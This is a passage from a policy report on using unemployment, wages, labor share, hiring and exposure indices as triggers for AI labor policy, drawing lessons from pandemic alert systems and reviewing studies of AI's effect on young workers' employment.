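Under another trigger, Germany paid hospitals for empty beds if their district had an incidence of at least 70 and less than a quarter of its ICU beds were free. Hospitals reported their own free beds and nobody audited the figures, so the Federal Audit Office feared underreporting. *Hospital Capacity Reporting in Germany During COVID-19* (Reif and Schubert, 2023) checked 394 districts and found no sign of misreporting large enough to matter, even though the program paid out more than €7 billion. This is mildly reassuring for triggers that would use AI companies' own figures, but companies may behave differently from hospitals.

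### The international alarm

Countries have sometimes hidden outbreaks. The first International Health Regulations, from 1969, required them to report only a few diseases. At the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022, David Heymann of the research institute Chatham House explained that some governments stayed silent to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies.

The current regulations, adopted in 2005, cover any serious health threat. Annex 2 gives national officials a decision instrument. They must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, to the World Health Organization (WHO). For other events, they answer four questions:

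- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The questions have no numerical thresholds, so officials can use them for a new disease.

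WHO's Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. This is guided discretion, since the International Health Regulations list the evidence to consider but leave the decision to one person.

WHO's separate system for influenza was more mechanical. It ranked outbreaks in six phases by how widely a new virus had spread, regardless of how ill it made people. When H1N1 swine flu reached phase 6 in June 2009, several governments' pandemic plans and vaccine contracts took effect. Most cases turned out to be mild, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) recounts how later reforms separated countries' own measures from the global phases.

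WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and called it a pandemic on March 11. The second announcement had no legal basis in the International Health Regulations, but a review committee found that most countries greatly increased their response only after it.

Many experts wanted a lower alert level so that WHO could warn countries before a full emergency. Zhang and Guo argue that a lower level would have achieved little, because governments often fail to provide money and vaccines even after a full alarm. In 2024, WHO's member states instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* notes that 11 of the 196 member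 countries rejected them and that WHO still can't force anyone to act.

The Director-General had to consider both levels when Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* announced an international emergency on May 17, 2026. The expert committee met two days later and agreed that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency, because the global risk was low (China Daily, 2026).

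### What a good trigger needs

Austin had a model of how the harm spreads, an indicator close to the harm, and measures whose effects it could estimate from experience. A government that wanted a similar trigger for AI and jobs would have a suitable indicator, but little basis for modeling how the harm spreads or estimating the effects of its measures.

Yang and colleagues could calculate the chance of a bed shortage because epidemiologists have equations for how infections lead to more infections. No comparable equation links insurers' use of AI to the number of clerks who lose their jobs, so a government could not calculate which hiring threshold would give a 95 percent chance of avoiding mass unemployment.

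Unemployment is a good indicator if the harm is lost income, because it counts many of the people affected. It is a much weaker indicator of whether people are losing political influence. The share of firms that use AI has the same weakness as the influenza phases of 2009, since both measure spread rather than damage.

The actions differ too. Unemployment benefits help people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Austin's officials had already seen what happened when they closed and reopened restaurants, but there is no similar record for limits on AI deployment. Even with daily data on every district, German researchers could not agree on how much the emergency brake had achieved.

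A government that still wanted to limit deployment could give the first limits an expiry date, as Germany did, and collect evidence while they lasted. It could also introduce them in some regions or occupations before others. Hamburg's early curfew was useful to researchers because they could compare the city with the rest of the country.

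## Unemployment, wages and labor share as indicators

Anthropic's economic policy framework uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger because people understand it, the government publishes it regularly, and it measures the health of the labor market directly. Because people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, Anthropic also advises governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor share.

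The latest US figures for four of these indicators are below. The first three come from the official jobs report, as collected in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), and the last comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Indicator | Latest figure | Published | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% (November 2026) | Monthly | Small |
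| Labor force participation rate | 61.8% (November 2026) | Monthly | Small, but new population estimates can make it jump each January |
| Average hourly earnings | $38.10, up 3.0% in a year (November 2026) | Monthly | Usually small |
| Labor share | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) | Quarterly | Several tenths of a percentage point |

### People who stop looking for work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) describes two monthly US government surveys. The household survey covers who is working and who is looking for work, and it produces the unemployment and participation rates. The employer survey covers jobs, hours and pay.

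The labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job, and the participation rate is the labor force as a share of the population aged 16 and over. Suppose a town has a labor force of 1,000, of whom 40 are unemployed, and then 20 claims clerks lose their jobs to AI. If all 20 look for work, the unemployment rate rises from 4 to 6 percent. If none of them do, they leave the labor force, and the rate is 40 out of 980, or 4.1 percent.

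Labor force participation would fall as the clerks gave up looking for work, but it also falls when more people retire or study. Retirement and study have less effect on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that this share was 80.7 percent in November 2026, the same as in October.

The national unemployment rate fell to 4% in November although employers cut 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Berger thinks the yearly decline is probably a statistical artifact. Each January, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates without correcting earlier months. In an experimental series that does correct them, the labor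 force grew by 337,000 over the year. This problem affects the unemployment rate much less, because an inflated population estimate raises both the number of unemployed people and the size of the labor force. Triggers should therefore use rates rather than counts where possible.

Some rates also mislead because they can rise when conditions improve. In November, 28 percent of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger notes that long-term unemployment had hardly changed, while the number of people unemployed for 14 weeks or less had fallen. A government worried that AI was making it harder to find work might misread the higher share as a warning. If a town has 70 short-term and 30 long-term unemployed people, and 10 of the short-term group find jobs, the long-term share rises from 30 to 33 percent even though more people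 are working.

### Job counts and trust in the figures

The number of jobs gets more attention than the unemployment rate, but the first estimates are much less reliable. The bureau cut its estimate of job growth in September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000 between one release and the next. Such revisions occur because some employers report late and because the bureau recalculates its seasonal adjustment.

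The bureau makes a larger correction once a year. In February 2026, according to *January 2026 Jobs Report*, it lowered its count of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000 and cut its estimate of job growth for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. A trigger that required job growth below 200,000 a year would not have been met under the first estimate. The household survey's weakness is that many people don't answer it. Its response rate was 64.3 percent in January 2026, lower than usual because of winter storms.

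Large revisions can also become a political problem. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports that President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, alleging without evidence that the numbers were "rigged". If a statistic automatically started a costly program or restricted a powerful industry, politicians would have an even stronger motive to interfere with it. A law creating such a trigger would need to protect the statisticians and specify whether a later revision could cancel an action already under way.

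### Wages

Wage data could show an effect that employment data does not. If an insurer can replace its claims clerks with AI, the clerks may accept a smaller raise to keep their jobs, which would not change the unemployment rate.

Average wages are a poor indicator of AI's effect on workers because they also depend on who is working. Suppose a company has five clerks who earn $20 an hour and five managers who earn $40, for an average of $30. If it lays off two clerks, the average rises to $32.50 without anyone getting a raise. AI that eliminated low-paid jobs first would therefore push up average pay. A statistical office can avoid this by tracking the same people, or a fixed mix of occupations, over time.

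Official wage series can also give conflicting results. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026, while Rainey reports inflation of 3.7 percent over roughly the same period, so real hourly earnings fell slightly. Hourly compensation, which includes benefits and covers the self-employed, rose by 4.2 percent in the year to the third quarter, or 0.7 percent after consumer inflation. The periods differ by a few months, but whether a rule triggered by falling real pay took effect would have depended heavily on which series it used.

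### How labor share works

Labor share is total pay divided by the value of what businesses produce. Let w be hourly pay, h the number of hours worked, y the quantity of output and p its price. Then

labor share = (w × h) / (p × y)

Dividing the top and bottom by p × h gives

labor share = (w / p) / (y / h)

Labor share is real hourly pay divided by output per hour, or productivity, so it falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay. This can happen even when nobody loses a job and everyone's hourly pay rises. For example, if labor share starts at 56 percent, real pay rises by 1 percent and productivity rises by 4 percent, the new share is 56 × 1.01 / 1.04, or about 54.4 percent.

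The formula works only if pay and output are adjusted with the same price index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its published figure for real hourly pay for consumer prices, but it adjusts output for the prices of what businesses produce. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose by 3.5 percent, productivity by 2.1 percent and output prices by 4.7 percent. Labor share therefore fell by 3.2 percent (1.035 / (1.047 × 1.021) ≈ 0.968), or about 1.7 percentage points. Published real hourly pay fell by 0.3 percent, and using that figure in the formula would give a fall in labor share of only 2.4 percent.

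The same figures help to explain the fall. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent, about the average since 1947. More unusually, pay rose more slowly than output prices, which economists would not normally take as a sign of a technological leap. Productivity growth did jump to an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, but quarterly figures swing widely, and the bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent.

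The bureau publishes labor share about five weeks after the end of each quarter, revises it about a month later, and revises it again after that. Its first figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 53.8 percent, then the lowest on record. A few months later, Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that the share had fallen to 54.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, also the lowest on record. This was possible only because the bureau had since raised its fourth-quarter figure above 54.1 percent. A trigger set to fire when labor share fell below 54 percent would have fired in March 2026, based on a figure that the bureau soon revised to above 54 percent.

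### What counts as labor's income

Economists disagree about how to calculate labor share, partly because it is hard to separate what the self-employed earn from their work from their other business income. A freelance illustrator's income is partly pay for hours worked and partly a return on equipment and reputation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. Suppose those employees average $50 an hour, and AI cuts the illustrator's earnings from $30 an hour to $15. If the illustrator's hours stay the same, the bureau counts $50 an hour as labor income both before and after the cut. Freelancers may be among the first to lose income to AI, and the official labor share would largely not reflect the loss.

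Another official series counts only employees, so it does not need this assumption. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's figure for pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The year 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income. The figure is about three percentage points below the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share, which excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households. The Commerce Department's figure would have crossed a 50 percent threshold while the Bureau's labor share stayed well above it.

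Labor share also depends on how statisticians count software, which is disputed. Suppose a company's output is worth $100 million and it pays its workers $60 million, including $10 million for programmers who write software for its own use. If statisticians treat the software as an expense, labor share is 60 percent. If they treat it as an investment, they add its $10 million value to output, and labor share becomes 60 / 110, or 54.5 percent. US statisticians have treated software as an investment since 1999 and research since 2013, and they recalculated earlier years to match. This makes sense because the company owns something that will last for years, but it means that labor share falls as companies spend more on software and research, even if no worker's pay changes. The accounts also credit all the extra income to the owners, although some programmers receive part of it as shares in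 the company.

Subtracting depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages, from output can even reverse the direction of a change in labor share. Suppose a company's output is 100, pay is 56 and depreciation is 15. Workers receive 56 percent of output, but 56 / 85, or 65.9 percent, of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment. If output stays at 100 while pay falls to 54.4 and depreciation rises to 18, because the company has bought computer chips that last only a few years, the first measure drops to 54.4 percent and the second rises to 54.4 / 82, or 66.3 percent. The second measure is better for judging how income is divided between workers and owners, since the money that replaces old chips is not available to either group, while the first is better for judging how much production still depends on people.

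Labor share was also falling long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the US, it dropped from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent by the mid-2010s. Economists attribute the decline to foreign competition, weaker unions, the growing power of large companies and earlier automation, but disagree on how much each contributed. A government that had set a threshold of 58 percent in 2000 would have blamed AI for a decline that happened without it. Comparing labor share with its earlier trend would help, as bank regulators do with credit. The recent fall of 1.7 percentage points in a year is much faster than the earlier average of about 0.4 points a year, although a single year may be unusual.

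### What a fall in labor share shows about harm

A falling labor share shows that pay has not kept up with the value of production, which can happen without workers becoming poorer. In the third quarter of 2026, labor share was the lowest since 1947, but hourly compensation bought slightly more than a year earlier.

Labor share can also stay stable while workers are harmed, because it counts a dollar paid to an executive the same as a dollar paid to a clerk. Suppose an insurer replaces 50 clerks who earn $40,000 a year with AI and hires 10 engineers at $200,000 to run it. The company still spends $2 million a year on these salaries, so its labor share stays the same if its output does, but it employs 40 fewer people.

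Labor share is more useful for questions about power and public money. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments and companies will come to need people less. A long decline in labor share would be consistent with that, though it could have other causes. Taxes on wages would also raise less relative to the size of the economy, which would give a finance ministry reason to consider taxing profits more heavily. The decline would be a weak reason to slow deployment, because labor share can fall even while every worker's pay rises.

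### Jobs never offered

A company can shrink its workforce without layoffs, the most visible sign of displacement. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims clerks, 15 percent of them leave each year, and AI lets the company stop replacing them. After three years it has 1,000 × 0.85³, or about 614 clerks, so it has cut about 386 positions without laying anyone off. The people who lose out are those it would have hired, and most of them will never know. Some will be counted as unemployed, while others will stay in education or take worse jobs.

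The US labor market in late 2026 combined few layoffs with little hiring. Rainey quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, who called this "low hire, low fire". Layoff figures would look healthy in such a market even if first jobs were hard to find. But AI may not be the cause of the weak hiring. Berger points out that when the labor force grows slowly, employers need to add only a few jobs to keep the unemployment rate steady.

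A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) suggests how misleading layoff counts could be. It models a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Each AI system applies to five firms per period, while a person submits about one application. Firms hire the cheapest suitable applicant, choosing a person over an AI system if they cost the same. They dismiss a worker only if replacing that worker with AI would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs.

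The human wage is set at 1 and a dismissal costs 2. If AI costs 0.7, replacing a worker saves 0.3 × 12, or 3.6, so firms dismiss workers. If AI costs 0.9, the saving is only 1.2, so they keep them.

| Cost of AI relative to the human wage | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Dismissals per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 9.2 | 0 |

Unemployment rose most when AI cost as much as human workers. Firms dismissed nobody in that case, but AI applicants filled most of the openings before people could. Cheap AI led to more dismissals, but it also made expansion profitable, and most of the dismissed workers found other jobs. A trigger based on layoffs would have activated in the two milder cases but not in the two worst.

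These numbers come from a model rather than real labor market data. Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration and held wages fixed, so people could not compete by accepting lower pay. The results also depend on how much more customers buy when prices fall. When AI cost 0.7 times the human wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 points if sales barely responded to lower prices and by 0.3 points if they responded strongly. But when AI and human workers cost the same, limiting AI to one application per period hardly changed the rise in unemployment, which was still 8.5 points.

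The simulation is a good reason to measure hiring directly. A government that relied on layoff data might conclude that AI was doing no harm even as companies stopped hiring.

### Indicators that could give earlier warning

The earliest candidate indicators measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is being used for. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) matched more than 13,000 AI tools with the skills that 923 US occupations require. It weighted each skill by its importance, how common it is and how far AI can automate it, then calculated its value in wages. AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7 percent of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. In computing and technology jobs, where adoption was already visible, the figure was 2.2 percent of US wages.

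The gap between the two percentages shows how far AI might spread, but not whether or when it will. Chopra and colleagues compare the index to a map of earthquake risk and say it does not predict job losses. They found that GDP, income and unemployment explain less than 5 percent of the variation in the index, and they take this as evidence that governments need new measures. This result shows that the index measures something different from those statistics, but showing that it gives early warning would require evidence that exposed places later lose jobs.

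The index also makes a poor trigger because it is very unlikely to fall. A skill counts as automatable once suitable tools exist, and those tools rarely disappear, so an action tied to the index might never end. Like capability tests, the index would be more useful for helping a statistical office choose which occupations to track.

Usage data are a more direct indicator of the harm because they record what people do with AI. Anthropic publishes an index of how people in different occupations and industries use its Claude models, and an AI company could update such data far more often than a government updates labor share. But Anthropic cautions that one company's data are incomplete. If an insurer switched to Claude from a rival's model, Claude usage would rise even though the insurer used no more AI than before. Usage data also don't show whether a clerk is using AI to settle more claims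 or training it as a replacement. Anthropic supports requiring AI companies and other firms to report on deployment and its effects on workers. Combined reports from all the large developers would account for customers switching between them, but officials would still need employment records to determine whether AI was helping workers or replacing them.

Job postings can be tracked daily, and they show falling demand for a type of worker well before it has much effect on employment. Chopra and colleagues cite an analysis of 285,000 firms, which found that demand for entry-level workers had weakened as employers shifted toward experienced ones. But postings are an imprecise measure of hiring, because one advertisement may cover 20 vacancies and a company may leave another online for months without intending to hire. Postings also fall when interest rates rise, so a decline concentrated in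 occupations exposed to AI would be more informative than a general one.

Hiring of young workers is probably the best early indicator available, because companies that expect to need fewer clerks can stop recruiting beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. Chopra and colleagues cite payroll records of millions of workers, in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to other workers. The number of young people in these jobs need not have fallen by that much. Young workers also suffer early in ordinary downturns, and separating that effect from AI's takes further study.

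Household surveys are often too small to follow such a narrow group. If a monthly survey reached 1,000 young people in exposed occupations and 10 percent were unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points even with a perfectly random sample, so a rise to 11 percent could easily be chance. Payroll records cover far more people, but the ones in this case belong to a private company, whose mix of customers can change. Governments already collect similar records when employers pay payroll taxes or unemployment insurance contributions. If employers also reported each worker's occupation, governments could publish new hires by age and occupation, which would give a trigger a broader and more stable source of data.

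## Telling AI's effect on jobs from other causes

Payroll data can show that fewer young people are working in occupations exposed to AI, but not why. To measure AI's effect on claims clerks, for example, an economist would have to compare the number at work today with the number who would be at work if AI had never spread. Nobody can observe the second number, called a counterfactual, so every study of AI and jobs depends on how the researchers estimate it.

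### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

Most studies use occupations that AI affects less as a guide. Suppose a city had 1,000 claims clerks and 1,000 roofers in 2022, and has 900 clerks and 1,050 roofers in 2026. If the number of clerks would otherwise have grown as fast as the number of roofers, AI has cost 150 clerks' jobs:

(900 − 1,000) − (1,050 − 1,000) = −150

Economists call this design difference-in-differences. The dividing line between before and after is usually November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

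The design assumes that, without AI, employment in the two occupations would have followed parallel trends. But clerks and roofers differ in many ways. For example, clerks can often work from home, and roofers depend on the construction industry. Anything other than AI that affects one occupation more than the other will look like an effect of AI.

The comparison can also miss a real effect if the exposure scores put occupations in the wrong group. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared seven sets of scores and found that they differ markedly because researchers make different assumptions. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use of AI.

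Finally, the design assumes that AI does not affect the comparison group. Suppose instead that AI eliminates 100 of the 1,000 clerks' jobs and all 100 clerks become roofers. There are now 900 clerks and 1,100 roofers, so clerks' employment is 18 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with roofers', although nobody is out of work. The comparison can also understate the damage. If clerks who lose their jobs stop paying for new roofs, both occupations shrink and the gap between them is smaller than the harm AI caused.

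### Conflicting results

The evidence that has attracted the most attention comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

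The gap does not measure how many jobs were lost. Total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Employment across all ages rose about 6 percent. A trigger based on the gap might have fired by now, while one based on total youth employment would have had almost no change to detect.

The decline in employment came from reduced hiring rather than more departures. Two patterns suggest that AI was a cause. First, the decline appeared mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it as an assistant, and higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. Second, the decline was steepest in the states that use Claude most.

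There are other reasons for caution. A large government survey shows a gap of 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP data show a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar decline in government records that link workers to their employers. These records identify industries rather than occupations, so Tucker compared more and less exposed industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, which is slight evidence against AI as the cause, since few employers could have reorganized their work around ChatGPT in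 its first months. However, some may have stopped hiring in anticipation.

Studies of the whole workforce have mostly found no effect of AI on jobs. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the shares of US workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release. They also found that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. These findings are compatible with the ADP results, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that found employment rose in more exposed sectors through 2024.

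Exposure scores show what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer has adopted it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. It ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

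Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use changed no differently from employment at other workplaces, even among young workers. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, at least in its first two years. However, the records end in December 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since. A comparison between employers can also miss effects that reach all of them. An insurer that has not adopted AI may still stop recruiting because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already has.

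Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, question the use of ChatGPT's release as the dividing line. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits. In AI-exposed groups, this chance began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off after it. They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release.

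| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap by June 2026 |
| Tucker | US workers aged 22 to 24 in more and less exposed industries | 12% decline in ten quarters |
| Yale Budget Lab | All US workers, by exposure of their jobs | Little change |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish users and non-users of AI chatbots | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
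| Frank and colleagues | US unemployment claims in more and less exposed occupations | Risk began rising before ChatGPT |

### Other explanations for the decline

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When Frank and colleagues leave interest rates out of their model, exposed occupations appear to suffer a large effect after the release. That effect disappears when they let rates affect exposed occupations differently from others. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also favor interest rates as the explanation, because job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

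Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with a measure of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. After they adjusted for it, the decline in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed fifth was almost unchanged, at 18 percentage points. But the measure uses interest rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office jobs. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025.

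Timing is another reason to doubt that interest rates explain everything. Rates stabilized and then fell, but the gap in the ADP data kept widening through June 2026. The unemployment claims in Frank and colleagues' study would not necessarily show this widening, because people who never get a first job usually can't claim benefits.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Young people's employment in exposed jobs held up unusually well in 2020, partly because much of the work could move online. Relative to employment in the least exposed jobs, it rose by about 13 percentage points and then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and need another explanation.

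Some of the decline may continue a much older trend. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) traced employment back to 2012 and found that exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before generative AI. Its method could detect a change in a trend only if the change was almost as large as the trend itself, so it can't show whether AI has made a modest difference.

Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point decline shrinks to 9 points. If young graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The ADP data alone can't show which is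 true.

Young workers also tend to do badly in jobs exposed to AI during downturns. Meng and Chen's *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before ChatGPT. The United States has not had a recession since 2020, but hiring has been weak, which has much the same effect on people looking for a first job. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, treats the low rate of hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

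None of these explanations accounts for the whole decline in hiring of young people, but several together might account for most of it. The decline has lasted so long, and is so concentrated where AI replaces tasks, that AI has probably reduced this hiring in some occupations. The size of the effect is very uncertain.

### What the null results rule out

If a study finds no effect, there may be none, or the study may be too imprecise to detect one. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how much job loss the studies that found no effect could have missed.

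Meng and Chen start from surveys of how people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent. In the relevant period, each hour spent with AI saved about 0.36 hours. Meng and Chen use this figure to calculate a benchmark they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the time saved into lower employment. For example, if an insurer's 100 clerks spend a tenth of their time using AI, they save 3.6 percent of their hours. Under full conversion, the insurer would employ 3.6 fewer clerks.

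In their model, an occupation's employment L changes according to

Δ log L = −q × h

Here h is the share of the occupation's working time that people spend using AI, and q measures how strongly employment responds. For small changes, Δ log L is close to the percentage change. If q is 0, AI has no effect on employment, and if q is 0.36, employers reduce employment by the full amount of time saved.

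Meng and Chen then repeated a version of the Budget Lab's comparison with data from the government's monthly household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3 percent relative to less exposed ones. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 5.0 percent to a rise of 7.6 percent. The largest fall in that range corresponds to a q of 0.39, the upper bound on the response. Since that is above 0.36, the data can't exclude full conversion.

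The size of the job loss can be estimated from the same numbers. A fall of 5.0 percent at a q of 0.39 implies that the share of time spent using AI was about 12.8 percentage points higher in the more exposed group (5.0 / 0.39). Under full conversion, that group's relative employment would have fallen by about 4.6 percent (0.36 × 12.8), which is just inside the interval. If 20 million people worked in those occupations, a 4.6 percent fall would be roughly 900,000 jobs.

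Meng and Chen's second main comparison follows an earlier study by Chandar, one of the researchers behind the ADP results. The comparison's upper bound is 0.45, above the benchmark of 0.35, so it doesn't rule out full conversion either.

These results don't show that AI destroyed any jobs. The best estimate in the first comparison is a small relative gain for exposed occupations, and the interval also includes a large gain. The null results rule out some possibilities, such as employers cutting twice as much labor as AI saves, which would require a q of 0.72. The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is narrow. An early version of one additional test excluded full conversion, but the result reversed when Meng and Chen increased the simulations from 499 to almost two million.

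The upper bound also depends on strong assumptions:

- AI use is proportional to the exposure score, so an occupation with twice the score spends twice as much of its time using AI.
- Employment responds equally strongly in every occupation, and the mix of occupations within each group stays the same.
- The surveys of AI use and of employment describe comparable workers.
- AI doesn't affect employment in the less exposed group, for instance by pushing displaced workers into it.
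- No other trend affects more and less exposed occupations differently.

The first assumption matters a great deal. If AI use rose with exposure slightly over 10 percent more steeply than Meng and Chen assume, the first comparison would rule out full conversion. Data on 22 broad occupational groups suggest that it rises only about a quarter as steeply as they assume. Full conversion would then reduce relative employment by only about 1 percent, far too little for the survey to detect. But a pattern across broad groups may not hold for individual occupations. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results, which makes such a close comparison less reliable.

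Some null results are stronger. Meng and Chen's separate calculation for Denmark suggests that at most about 36 percent of the time saved became lost jobs, although it uses a different model and makes its own strong assumptions.

A government should therefore not treat "no detected effect" as evidence of no effect. If a trigger required a statistically significant decline in exposed occupations, the Budget Lab comparison would not set it off, even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts. Researchers reporting to the government should have to state both their best estimate and the largest job loss consistent with their data. The same surveys will become more informative as people use AI more. If the difference in AI use between the two groups doubled, turning every saved hour into job cuts would mean a relative decline of about 9 percent, which would be easier to detect, but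 by then the loss would be twice as large. Meng and Chen recommend collecting data on AI hours by occupation, which would improve the estimates sooner.

More data won't help if the indicator is ambiguous. A widely used index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) subtracts the growth rate of total hiring from that of hiring for AI skills. It rises by 5 points if AI hiring grows by 5 percent and total hiring is flat, but also if AI hiring is flat and total hiring falls by 5 percent. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) proves that researchers can't use this index and employment data alone to work out how many jobs AI has displaced, however many years of data they have. Publishing the underlying hiring counts would remove one source of error but leave others, such as a slump that reduces both AI hiring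 and employment.

### Asking employers

A government could avoid these statistical problems by asking employers why they laid people off. New York tried this in 2025 by adding a checkbox for layoffs caused by AI or automation to the notices that larger employers must give of mass layoffs. The state law requiring these notices is modeled on the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice had cited AI in the year since the change.

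Public announcements attribute far more job cuts to AI than New York's notices do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. These made up 21 percent of all cuts announced in the 2026 period. Although the firm's count is national, at least some of these cuts very likely belonged on a New York notice.

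Employers have more reason to cite AI when they announce layoffs publicly than when they report them on an official form. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather attribute a layoff to AI than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Investors may even welcome the news. Citing AI on an official form brings no such benefit and could attract regulators or lawyers. An employment lawyer told Giella that employers also lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

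Even honest employers might not know which of their layoffs AI caused. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system, loses a large customer and faces higher borrowing costs, then lays off 100 clerks. It might have laid off 60 of them without AI, but nobody can tell which 60.

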